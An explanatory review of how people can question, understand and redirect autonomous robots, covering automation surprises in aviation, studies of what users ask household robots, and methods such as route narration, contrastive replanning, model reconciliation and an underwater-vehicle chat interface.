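# Two-way communication with autonomous robots: questioning, understanding and redirecting machines that surprise their operators

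## What makes a robot unpredictable, and how could talking with it help?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements. Robot vacuum cleaners, warehouse carriers and driverless cars are examples, and all sometimes do things their owners or operators did not expect. With two-way communication, a person can ask the robot what it is doing and why, receive an answer, and change its course. The robot can also ask a person a question when it lacks information. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have built interfaces for parts of this exchange. They do not yet know how far people can trust the answers, or whether the answers help anyone control the robot.

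Suppose a household robot has the job of clearing the kitchen table. It carries two bowls to the sink, leaves a mug on the table, drives into the hallway and stops there, facing the wall. Several quite different causes could produce this odd behaviour, and it would look the same to the owner in each case.

The robot may have a goal or be in a mode that the owner cannot see. Perhaps the battery ran low and the software switched from clearing to charging, but somebody had moved the charging dock the night before. Or the camera software may have classified a strip of sunlight on the kitchen floor as a spill. If the robot runs on a learned policy, its movements may not suit the room because the table stands half a metre from its place in every training example. The robot may also be working exactly as its designers intended, withdrawing whenever a child comes close, and the owner never heard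 of that rule. The surprise then comes from the owner's mental model, the idea of how the robot decides that the owner uses to predict what it will do.

Depending on the cause, the right response is to put the dock back, correct the robot about the spill, move the table, or leave the robot alone. An owner who can only watch has to guess which. In the World Economic Forum's *Should we trust robots, and should they trust us?*, a space roboticist describes buying an autonomous vacuum cleaner to save time, then robot-proofing every room, often daily, to suit needs that the machine might or might not have had.

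### The parts of a robot

Most robots contain some version of the same four parts. Perception turns camera images, laser ranges and touch readings into an estimate of what is where. A planner chooses a sequence of actions or a path before the motors carry it out. Some robots instead use a policy, a programmed or learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action, and many combine the two. The controller converts the chosen movement into motor commands and corrects small errors many times a second. A safety backup, such as a bumper switch or an automatic brake, can override everything else. A true explanation of an action has to include information from the part that produced it. If the bumper switch halted the robot, the planner's records may contain a sound plan and no reason for the halt.

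For a programmed planner, engineers write down the available actions, the conditions and penalty for each, and the goal. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal with a low total penalty. When somebody asks why the robot went through the hallway, the software can in principle retrieve the reason, for instance that an entry for "spill" raised the penalty for the kitchen route. The entry may be false, but the software has a record of how it led to the action.

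A vision-language-action model does the job differently. It is a neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers start from a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet, and then, as *AnyCamVLA* (2026) describes, train it further on recordings of robot movements. In the usual notation, the resulting policy is

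a_t ~ π_θ(· | o_t, l)

At each moment t, the network receives an observation o_t and an instruction l, and assigns probabilities to possible actions. The software then draws an action a_t from those probabilities. The network's learned weights, θ, are a very large set of numbers, and no engineer wrote any of them to mean "avoid spills".

Some of these systems are made of separate modules. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) divides them into perception, "brain" and action modules. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a chain of modules whose outputs grow more concrete, from a plan in words, through a map of places to act on, to raw motor commands. A conventional motion planner can be one of the modules. Someone questioning the robot can inspect these intermediate outputs where they exist, although the step from one output to the next may still be an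 opaque neural network.

### How learned policies go wrong

Learned policies can look competent for reasons an observer would not suspect. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined three vision-language-action models in simulation. Models of this kind score above 90% on LIBERO, a standard benchmark whose test tasks closely resemble its training tasks. One task was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they changed the instruction to "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made nearly the same movement.

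These demonstrations are individual cases, but the scores support them. Changing the object positions or the task brought success close to zero in many settings. There were exceptions, such as one group of tasks in which π0.5, the strongest of the three models, still had a success rate of 0.38 after objects moved. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had largely memorised movements and layouts. Anyone who had watched only the successful runs would reasonably have believed that the arm looked for the bottle and followed the instruction.

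It is also hard to guess which changes will matter. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports success falling from 95% to below 30% after modest changes, with camera viewpoint and the robot's starting position among the most damaging. A newer model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeds 88.1% of the time with noisy sensors and does no worse when the instruction is reworded, but its success rate falls to 9.8% when the camera pose changes. *HAF-VLA* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, includes a box-carrying task in which the target table was moved 30 cm, a change most people would handle without thinking. The success rate of π0.5 fell by 30 percentage points to 40%, and that of the study's own model fell by 13.3 points.

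Developers can also miss some of this unpredictability if they look only at average scores. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, ran a policy through simulated household tasks and paired each normal run with a run that differed in a single respect. After one change of camera angle, four of the 80 paired runs went from success to failure and four went from failure to success, so the average success rate stayed the same. To make such pairs comparable, the researchers had to fix the policy's random seed, the number that determines its random draws, because otherwise the same policy did not repeat its sequence of actions. When an operator asks such a robot "why did you do that?", part of an honest answer may be that a random draw could have come out differently.

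### What pilots asked their autopilots

Machines puzzled engineers long before neural networks controlled robots. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial process plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who often has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Taking over is also hard because a person who has not been controlling the plant lacks a feel for its current state. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel.

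Bainbridge argues that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person checking its decisions has little basis for telling good ones from bad. She calls this job "an impossible task". If someone must check the details, she argues, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace that the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited her list in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persist.

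The most detailed evidence comes from airliners. A flight management system steers the aircraft along a programmed path and switches between modes, sometimes without a command from the crew. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected reports from 135 Boeing 737-300 pilots, out of 887 who received a questionnaire. In one case, the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where it should have started descending. Air traffic control had earlier held the crew at a lower altitude than planned, and the crew had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. By the time they worked this out, airspeed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots, and the computer then compensated with a descent of 6,000 feet per minute.

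The same researchers gave 20 pilots a simulated flight and asked how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen described a procedure that left the autothrottles connected. At that speed, the autothrottles would have pushed the throttles forward again.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use "automation surprise" for situations in which a crew does not expect what the automation does or fails to do. Extending a list by Earl Wiener, they report the questions pilots asked when describing incidents: what the system was doing, why it did that, what it would do next, and how to stop it. Surprises were most likely when the system acted without an instruction immediately beforehand, the crew's mental model had gaps, and feedback about present and future behaviour was weak. These questions and conditions also apply to the robot in the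 hallway.

Experience alone may not correct an operator's mistaken mental model of a machine. For *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe analysed 178 questionnaires in which airline pilots explained puzzling but correct autopilot behaviour. The share of pilots who gave only acceptable explanations was 83% in the easiest scenario and 21% in the hardest. Flight experience made no measurable difference. In the easiest scenario, a pilot flying by hand would have run into the same limits as the autopilot, whereas the hard ones depended on calculations hidden inside the flight computer. This is discouraging for learned robot policies, which may also solve familiar tasks by unfamiliar means.

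### Why a screen and a stop button are not enough

In a two-way exchange, a person can query, understand and redirect a robot. Querying means asking for information, such as the robot's current goal or the reason for its last action. Understanding means using the reply to correct one's mental model of the robot, and redirecting means changing what it is doing with a command, a correction, new information or a stop. The robot can also ask questions, as in remote assistance, where a vehicle sends a question to a distant person and uses the answer in its decision. In *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016) propose that users should be able to request a robot's capabilities, goals, progress, sensor inputs, reliability and any unexpected events, in a form they can understand.

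A status display carries information only from the machine to the operator, and its designers decided in advance what it would show. Cockpits displayed the active flight mode, but crews generally discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement, for example when it flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Woods and Sarter therefore distinguish the presence of data from "observability", the mental work needed to get meaning out of the data.

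A stop button lets a person tell a robot only one thing, which is to stop. The owner still doesn't know whether the surprising behavior will happen again tomorrow. The button is also no help when a driverless car has already stopped beside a traffic cone.

Woods and Sarter think combining the two is still a poor arrangement. People who can see what is wrong with a machine's solution, but can influence it only by taking over, must either leave it the whole job or step into a deteriorating situation without its help. Woods and Sarter want users to be able to dictate particular steps at some times and give a general correction at others. The owner of the household robot, for example, would like to say "that is sunlight, carry on".

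Such a sentence has to pass between two very different parties. Frijns, Schürer and Koeszegi (2021), in *Communication Models in Human–Robot Interaction*, criticise models that depict the human and the robot as similar partners, and argue for treating the exchange as asymmetric. The two perceive differently. A laser scanner can measure the distance to a wall precisely but miss a glass door that a person recognises by its handle. Their concepts also differ. The owner knows a mug as something that may be hot, or somebody's favourite, while the robot may represent it as a region of an image with a label and a score. People also have background knowledge that nobody thought to program into the robot. The space roboticist mentions an autonomous car that could not tell whether a cyclist was staying or going, because the rider was balancing at an intersection without putting a foot down.

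Fluent speech can conceal this gap. Frijns and colleagues warn that humanlike communication may make people expect too much of a robot. The nonsense instruction in the salad-dressing experiment shows that an arm that accepts English sentences can seem to understand them when it doesn't. Even when a robot handles language well, the component that interprets the words may not be the one that moves the arm. In the 2026 model that coped well with rewording, a high-level planner handles the new wording, which never reaches the network that produces the movements.

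### From an answer to oversight

An explanation here is information that a robot gives about the causes of its behaviour, in words, numbers or pictures. It is faithful if it names the actual causes and plausible if people find it convincing, and it can be one without the other. If the robot in the hallway says it is waiting for the floor to dry, the owner may well believe it, even though the true cause is a low battery. A printout of battery voltages and mode numbers might be faithful but unconvincing.

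The worst case is confabulation, a fluent answer not based on any record of what the robot did or computed. A language model without access to those records can easily produce one. A policy that writes out its reasoning before it moves may still move in ways that don't match it. *Do What You Say* (2025) found that such a policy still made wrong movements because of spurious associations between words and objects, and added a check to filter them out.

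Faithfulness matters here because it contributes to oversight, a person's ability to notice that a robot is going wrong and change the outcome in time. An answer improves oversight only if it is faithful, the person understands it, the person then predicts the robot better and acts in time, and the robot complies. For example, if each of these five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about 59% of the time. A stop command can work without the early conditions, since a person can halt a robot without knowing why it misbehaved, but correcting the robot and letting it continue requires all five.

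People may not understand a robot's answer even when it is true. Theodorou and colleagues cite a study in which people without a technical background neither understood nor remembered information from sensors, although they could grasp basic ideas of machine learning. Even people who understand an explanation may be unable to predict what the robot will do next. An owner may understand that the robot mistook sunlight for a spill this morning, but not know how it will respond to a shadow, or to the same sunlight if its random choices turn out differently.

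Operators can lose time before they realise something is wrong. In a flight simulator, Sarter and Woods cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the instrument where the indication had disappeared. Woods and Sarter add that trouble increases the need for information and communication, so a clumsy interface requires the most attention when the operator has the least to spare.

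A machine can fail to comply even when its operators know what they want it to do. Six pilots in the 1993 survey reported that they could not get out of the automatic approach mode when they needed to. In one of these cases, air traffic control suddenly asked the crew to hold their altitude and turn left by 90 degrees. The crew selected two other modes in turn, but neither would engage, and they finally switched off all the automatic flight systems.

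## What do people want to ask a robot?

The pilots who described being puzzled by their autopilots had been flying the aircraft when it happened. Researchers have studied people's questions for household robots in an easier setting, where participants watch a video or read a description and write down what they would ask.

### What 100 people asked

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people for *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* through Prolific, an online service that supplies research participants. They prepared 15 videos, averaging about 35 seconds, of robots doing chores such as folding laundry, cooking shrimp and putting groceries away. They also wrote seven reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out, a few of which mentioned a failure such as a broken plate. Each participant saw four or five videos and two reports, and after each one wrote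 two questions about the robot's behaviour and two broader questions that such a robot should be able to answer. Participants also rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5.

This produced 2,037 questions. The researchers discarded 144, mostly commands phrased as questions, and sorted the remaining 1,893 into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. The sorting involves some judgement. A second person who re-sorted a sample of 96 questions agreed with the first on 79% of them.

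| Category | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details | 21.4% | "Did you power off the washing machine?" |
| Capabilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| Performance assessment | 10.7% | "How easy did you find closing the cupboard?" |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you bump into the bed?" |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | "What items do we have to make a meal?" |
| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" |
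| How the robot knew | 6.4% | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" |
| Mental state | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
| How the robot decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |
| Technical details | 2.7% | "How do you see the objects around you?" |

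What people asked depended on what they had already seen. Execution details made up 36% of the questions about written reports but 16% of those about videos, presumably because a viewer can see details such as which cupboard the robot opened. Someone who comes home to a finished job may therefore need a different interface from someone who works beside the robot.

Pilots had also wanted to know what the autopilot would do next and how to stop it. Only 29 of the 1,893 household questions, about 1.5%, asked what the robot would do next, probably partly because participants were watching edited clips of completed tasks and had nothing to prevent. Participants were unlikely to ask about stopping the robot because the instructions called for questions that require the robot to explain itself. Some may still have been trying to correct it. One asked whether the robot wasn't afraid that a plate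 would fall if left on the edge of the counter. Wachowiak and colleagues note that this could be a question about the robot's assessment or a hint to move the plate.

### Frequent questions and important ones

The most common questions were not the ones people rated most important. Questions about potential issues, which include hypothetical difficulties and how the robot makes sure it acts correctly, made up only 6.1% of the dataset but had the highest average importance, 4.01 out of 5. Why-questions, the focus of most explainable robotics research, ranked second to last at 3.58, above questions about the robot's mental state at 3.53. These averages come from a statistical model that adjusts for some people rating everything highly.

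The differences are modest. No category averaged below 3.5, and the 0.43-point gap between potential issues and why-questions is smaller than the standard deviation of participants' general rating levels (0.58). Participants also rated only the questions they had written themselves, and might have found someone else's why-questions more important.

Those questions may have seemed less pressing because the videos came from public demonstrations in which the robots mostly did well. If the lunchbox is fine, it hardly matters why the robot packed an orange. A question about what happens when the robot drops something is relevant to every future working day, and it is also harder to answer. A log can show whether the robot switched off the washing machine, and *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* describes a system that searches logs for such answers. To answer questions about events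 that have not happened yet, the robot needs some way of predicting its own behaviour.

Participants with more experience of robots asked different questions. The 76 who rated their own experience at 3 or less on a scale of 1 to 7 devoted 23.3% of their questions to execution details and 9.8% to the state of the surroundings, compared with 15.7% and 3.1% for the other 24. The more experienced group devoted a larger share of its questions to potential issues (by 4.6 percentage points) and to how the robot made decisions (by 3.5 points). If this holds more generally, a robot that gives information only when asked will tell novices less about the matters that participants rated as most important. But 24 people is a small group, and "experienced" overstates their background, since only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot.

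Participants with warmer attitudes towards robots rated their questions as more important. Attitudes and experience together accounted for only 14.1% of the variation, so they would be a poor guide to what a particular owner cares about.

### When an explanation is wanted at all

A robot that explained every movement would soon become tiresome. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) showed 16 videos to 186 participants to find out which events call for an explanation. Their data page, *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (2024), lists four videos of ordinary success and two each of errors, inabilities, uncertainty, inefficient movement, breaches of social norms and unforeseen circumstances. In one, the robot drives between two people talking, and they have to step back. In another, it cannot reach some crisps because they are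 too high.

Participants then rated what the robot should do next. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) lists the six options: apologise, explain why it acted as it did, say what is happening, say what it will do next, ask for help, or continue without comment. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated options in every type of situation except ordinary success. The other responses suited far fewer situations.

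This is compatible with the low rating of why-questions in the later dataset if people care about the reason for an action mainly when the action has gone wrong or puzzled them. Twelve of the 16 survey videos showed something other than a smooth success. The video survey also compared a why-explanation with an apology or a request for help, rather than comparing why-questions with other questions, as the dataset did.

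*Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) reports a similar result for failures. In the experiment, 372 participants watched a robot fail to hand over a cup, not knowing that the cup was slightly out of its reach. The researchers varied how much the robot's movements revealed about the cause and whether it shook its head. Participants wanted an explanation in all six versions, even when the movements revealed more of the cause. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed them.

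People can also want an explanation when nothing has failed. Participants in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) wanted explanations of failures so that they could fix or reprogram the robot. But when the robot did something unexpected that was not a failure, they wanted to understand how it thinks so that they could repair their mental model of it.

### What makes a kitchen robot surprising

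Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, tried to turn this into a rule a robot could apply. In their example, a user tells a robot to move dirty cups from a table to the dishwasher. The table is nearer, but the robot drives to the dishwasher first and opens it. The plan is sensible, but someone watching might think the robot has misunderstood.

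The researchers showed each of 33 volunteers from universities and other academic institutions a picture of a kitchen robot and three to six written scenarios, each describing an action likely to be unexpected. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). For example, if the chance of wanting an explanation is 50% at one level of surprise, it is about 77% at the next. The interval may be too narrow because the 120 answers came from only 33 people.

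Participants then rated how useful they found six kinds of explanation. The highest-rated kind averaged 4.38 out of 5 and named the key circumstances behind the action, such as the dishwasher door being closed. Longer explanations scored lower. Adding a redundant action reduced the average to 4.06, while a long list of the robot's current beliefs scored 3.88 and a long list of its intentions 3.34. Explanations that left out the circumstances and gave only the action or only the overall goal scored below 1.6.

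These ratings measure only plausibility, because participants could not check whether an explanation was faithful. A false story about a closed door might have scored just as well. In the video survey and the question dataset, participants reported what they wanted after watching or reading. Nobody had to use an answer to catch a robot's mistake, so the results do not show which answers would make someone a better supervisor.

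### An algorithm for detecting surprise

Wang and colleagues propose a method for belief-desire-intention robots. Such a robot keeps explicit lists of its beliefs and goals, and commits to plans from a library that engineers have written. Because each plan is a sequence of named actions, the software can predict whether the next action will puzzle the user.

For every action a, the software stores a set N(a) of the actions that the user expects to follow it. Opening a door, for example, may have "go through the door" in its set. When the robot adopts a plan with actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, the algorithm takes each neighbouring pair in turn and applies one test:

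if aᵢ₊₁ ∉ N(aᵢ), explain aᵢ₊₁ and add it to N(aᵢ)

Suppose the plan is to enter the kitchen, go to the dishwasher, open it and go to the table. If the set for "enter the kitchen" contains only "go to the table", the software marks the trip to the dishwasher as surprising and prepares an explanation. It also adds the trip to the set, on the assumption that the user now knows about it, so the robot makes it without comment next time. Engineers can fill the sets with common pairs in advance. If they leave the sets empty, the robot explains every new pair once. They can also keep separate sets for each user, since the person who gave the order knows more than someone who walks in halfway through.

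A second algorithm chooses the content by collecting the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan, then searching forward for the first action that will change one of them. In the dishwasher example, it finds the closed door and the action that opens it, so the robot can say something like "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going to open it first."

This method is appealing because it needs only a list of action pairs, but such a list captures little of what a person expects. The household robot that stopped in the hallway would probably pass the test, because stopping after driving is normal and only the location makes the stop odd. The robot that mistook sunlight for a spill might also pass if its owner expects it to wipe the floor after finding a spill. The algorithm looks for surprising actions, so it can miss a mistaken action that fits an expected sequence. As written,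 the loop also never tests the first action of a plan, which has no action before it.

The method also depends on having named actions to compare. A vision-language-action model that outputs movements directly does not produce named actions, so engineers would have to add a component that divides the movements into recognisable steps. Wang and colleagues have so far built a prototype in simulation and have not tested it with users, so it is unknown whether the robot would speak up at moments that people find surprising.

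### How appearance changes the expected answer

The explanation people expect also depends slightly on what the robot looks like. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 UK participants a picture of one of three robots. Toyota's one-armed Human Support Robot scores about 10 out of 100 for human likeness in a standard database, the small humanoid Nao scores 46, and Nadine, which looks like a woman, scores 97. Each participant read about ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot.

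The researchers classed an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied a mental capacity such as thinking, wanting or perceiving. By this definition, 64% of explanations were anthropomorphic for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation with human likeness was weak (0.18), and the researchers did not correct for testing many correlations. The share was high even for the least humanlike robot, partly because the definition was broad. "The fridge was empty" counted as anthropomorphic because the robot must have perceived the fridge, although a robot with a camera could truthfully give that reason without claiming to have a mind.

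Explanations that mentioned sensors or scanning were most common for the Toyota robot. Feelings appeared only four times in the 1,800 explanations for the three robots. Only two explanations mentioned an alternative the robot had rejected, but 28% of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected named an alternative, as when a participant asked why the robot had thrown away the milk without asking first. People may want such comparisons without expecting a robot to offer them. Kopecka and Such point out that the explanations people expect may differ from those they would prefer or find useful.

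Participants were also less likely to expect the more humanlike robots to cite an instruction from the user, though this correlation was weak too (−0.16). Kopecka and Such suggest that people may see a machine-like robot as a tool that takes orders and be more reluctant to see a humanlike one that way. If the correlation holds up, the owner of a humanlike robot might attribute surprising behaviour to something the robot noticed or wanted, and forget an order they had given it earlier.

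## How does a robot answer questions about what it did?

A robot needs a record of what it did to answer questions about its past. Robots with programmed planners usually have one, because engineers save positions, plans, detected objects and error messages in log files for debugging. An office worker who wants to know why a delivery is late cannot read those files, so researchers have developed several ways to turn the logs into answers. The simplest methods retell what happened, while others work out why the robot did one thing rather than another.

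### Narrating a route

The CoBots at Carnegie Mellon University are wheeled robots that carry objects and guide visitors around several floors of connected buildings. *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions* (Marquart, 2016) reports that they had driven more than 1,000 km, much of it out of their developers' sight. Veloso (2017), who leads the research, lists questions people might ask a returning CoBot, including "What happened by the elevator?" and "Why are you late?"

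*Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) presents software that describes a CoBot's route in English. The robot's map is a network of points joined by straight edges. Each point has coordinates, a building and a floor, and each edge has a length and a travel time. A visitor would learn little from a program that only read out the lengths and turns ("I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left").

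The software therefore has three settings. Abstraction controls whether it describes the trip in raw coordinates, angles and distances, left and right turns, or named rooms and corridors. Specificity controls whether it gives one sentence for the whole trip, one for each floor, or one for each stretch. Locality controls whether it covers the whole route, a single building or floor, or the area around one landmark. Together, the settings allow 36 descriptions of the same trip.

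To describe a route, the software chooses the vocabulary, labels points along the route with landmarks, and discards any part the person did not ask about. It then divides the rest into segments, fills in a sentence template for each, and joins the sentences with "then".

In one trip described in the paper, the robot travels from office 3201 to office 7416. A researcher who asks for a full account in terms of landmarks hears that the robot started at office 3201, went through the 3200 corridor, took the elevator to the seventh floor, crossed a bridge, passed the kitchen, went through the 7400 corridor and reached office 7416. Someone who asks for a brief account of the seventh floor, in distances and times, hears "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

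Rosenthal and colleagues ran all 36 versions on 24 random routes and counted the words. Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and the briefest averaged between 10 and 18. The settings changed the length, but the researchers did not test whether listeners understood the robot better. They ran the software on planned routes, and it treats planned and completed trips alike, so the test does not show how well it would report a detour.

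The templates contain places, distances and times. If a CoBot waited four minutes for an elevator, the narration could include the long travel time, but there is no template for the reason.

### Asking a planner about the alternative

People who ask "why?" often have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that the money was there. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person was probably asking why he robbed anything at all.

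Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". They classed about 90% of all the questions as contrastive, meaning they had the form "why A rather than B?" That share is far larger than in the household-robot dataset, but the definitions differ. In the most common type, with 75 questions, participants asked why the plan contained a certain action, and the researchers counted leaving the action out as the alternative.

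A planner can answer such a question by trying the alternative. Suppose the household robot has to carry a mug to the sink, and its planner adds one penalty point for every second of driving and 60 for crossing a spill. The hallway route takes 40 seconds, so it gets 40 points. The direct route across the kitchen takes 15 seconds, but the camera software has recorded a strip of sunlight as a spill, so that route gets 15 + 60 = 75 points. The planner picks the hallway, and the owner asks why the robot did not go straight across the kitchen.

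The software turns this question into a constraint, φ, which requires the plan to cross the kitchen floor. It adds φ to the original planning problem Π to create a restricted problem, written Π × φ. Any plan that solves the restricted problem also solves the original one. The same planner then searches again and returns a new plan, π′, which the software checks against the original problem and displays beside the old plan, π. The difference in cost is

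C(π′) − C(π) = 75 − 40 = 35

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) specifies four parts of the comparison: the actions kept, the actions removed, the actions added, and the difference in cost. Itemising the cost would help the owner much more than just reporting "35 points worse", because it would show that 60 of the direct route's 75 points are for a spill that does not exist. If the owner deletes the spill and the planner runs again, the direct route costs 15 points and beats the hallway by 25.

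Krarup and colleagues tested whether the method is fast enough for conversation by generating 840 random questions about 12 standard planning problems. For each problem, the median question added less than four seconds to the planning time, although the slowest question overall added 117 seconds. For 86 questions, the planner found no plan within its three-minute limit (six minutes for one problem). The researchers had already replaced questions whose alternatives were provably impossible, so these failures do not show that the remaining alternatives could not work. A robot that reported "I could not have done that" after such a failure might be wrong. Thirty of the 86 failures came from questions that removed an action from the plan, the type the 15 participants had asked most often.

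Some random questions led to better plans than the original. The largest improvement shortened a plan of 256 time units by 85. If someone asked why the robot had not followed the shorter plan, the true answer would be that the planner ran out of time before finding it.

Another limit is that people have to phrase the alternative using actions and objects that the planner has names for. The planner can also satisfy a constraint in a pointless way. If the owner asks why the robot didn't open the dishwasher, the new plan may have the robot open the door and immediately close it again. Krarup and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

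A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in circumstances that would have led to a different outcome, whereas replanning changes the action and keeps the circumstances the same. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual explanations for a home robot that asks people for help. The robot detects a person, approaches, asks, and confirms that the person has helped. The software builds a causal model of how conditions such as the person's distance affect the result, and looks for changes that would have turned a failure into a success. The robot might report that it did not ask because the nearest person was six metres away, and that it would have asked someone within three metres.

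Engineers can also explain failures using a behaviour tree, a branching chart of the conditions and actions a robot works through. Love and colleagues describe a 2024 system by LeMasurier and colleagues that generates these explanations with either sentence templates or a language model. The approach relies on a single tree containing the robot's whole decision process, so an explanation would miss any cause outside the tree.

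### Supplying the missing fact

A person may need only one fact to make sense of a plan. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. To move a block, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the toppling risk would think tucking the arm wastes time.

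Model reconciliation treats this as a difference between two models of the task. The robot's model, Mᴿ, is the description its planner works from, including the starting state and the effects of each action. Mᴴ is the person's version of it. The robot's plan π* is the cheapest in Mᴿ, but the person can think of a cheaper one in Mᴴ. The software looks for the smallest set of corrections that turns Mᴴ into a model M̂ in which

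C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂)

The left side is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model, and the right side is the cost of the best plan in that model. The search starts from the person's model and makes one correction at a time until the two costs are equal.

For Fetch, the models differ on three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The first fact is enough to make the robot's plan the best one, so the robot mentions only that one.

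Such a short explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Someone who later discovers that driving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking lowers it, will expect an extra step and again think the plan is wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues also define "monotonic" explanations, which need more detail but remain valid whatever other differences the person discovers.

The method needs a copy of the person's mental model, which nobody can obtain directly. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has one, and that the person can plan as well as the computer. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) drops the first assumption. The robot offers an explanation, the person responds, and the software uses each response to work out what the person believes. Both sides' knowledge must still be expressed in formal logic.

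A more serious problem is that the method corrects the person even when the robot is wrong. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) likewise defines an explanation as an update to the human's model that makes the robot's plan the best one. In the example of the strip of sunlight, the software would tell the owner that there is a spill in the kitchen, replacing the owner's true belief with the robot's false one. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the person could reject the explanation and negotiate a change to the robot's model, but do not develop the idea.

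Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, allow corrections in both directions. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why it can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model picks out the action and the object and compares them with the robot's records in a fixed order:

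1. If the robot's database has no such type of object, the robot explains that the object is unknown to it.
2. If the action is on the list of those available now, the robot answers that it can do it after all.
3. If the robot has not located the object in the current scene, it gives that as the reason.
4. If the action is on the list of blocked actions, the robot names the unmet condition. Otherwise it explains that it has not been trained to do this.

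The user's question reveals the relevant belief, so the robot does not need a full copy of the user's mental model. If the robot replies that it can't open the drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can object that it is closed, and the software changes the record.

### Chatting with an underwater vehicle

An operator usually cannot see an autonomous underwater vehicle, and radio or sonar contact may be patchy. Helen Hastie's group at Heriot-Watt University and the company SeeByte built a chat interface, MIRIAM, that runs beside the operator's map. MIRIAM is mixed-initiative, meaning either side can start an exchange. It sends mission updates unprompted, and the operator can type a question at any time.

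*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes software that answers "why" and "why not" questions about an autonomous vehicle's behaviour. An expert watched videos of missions and explained the behaviour aloud, and the researchers used these comments to build a decision tree that links each behaviour to its possible reasons. To answer a question, the software compares the tree with the mission's status and history, assigns each reason a confidence level, and puts the result into a template. Confidence is "high" above 80%, "medium" from 40% to 80%, and "low" below 40%.

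In one exchange, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. MIRIAM answers with medium confidence that the vehicle may be getting a GPS fix (checking its position by satellite) or moving to a safe depth. When the operator asks again after more data have arrived, MIRIAM confirms the GPS fix with high confidence. If the operator asks a "why not" question, such as why the vehicle is not doing a particular target, MIRIAM explains the procedures the vehicle follows in that situation.

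The researchers showed three such exchanges on video to 21 people who worked with software for underwater vehicles. One group of seven saw every possible reason in detail, another saw only the most likely reason in detail, and the last saw every reason in brief. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much the explanations had increased their understanding of what the vehicle was doing. The brief lists averaged 6.14, the detailed lists 5.57 and the single detailed reasons 5.19. Ratings of how well participants understood how the vehicles work followed the same order.

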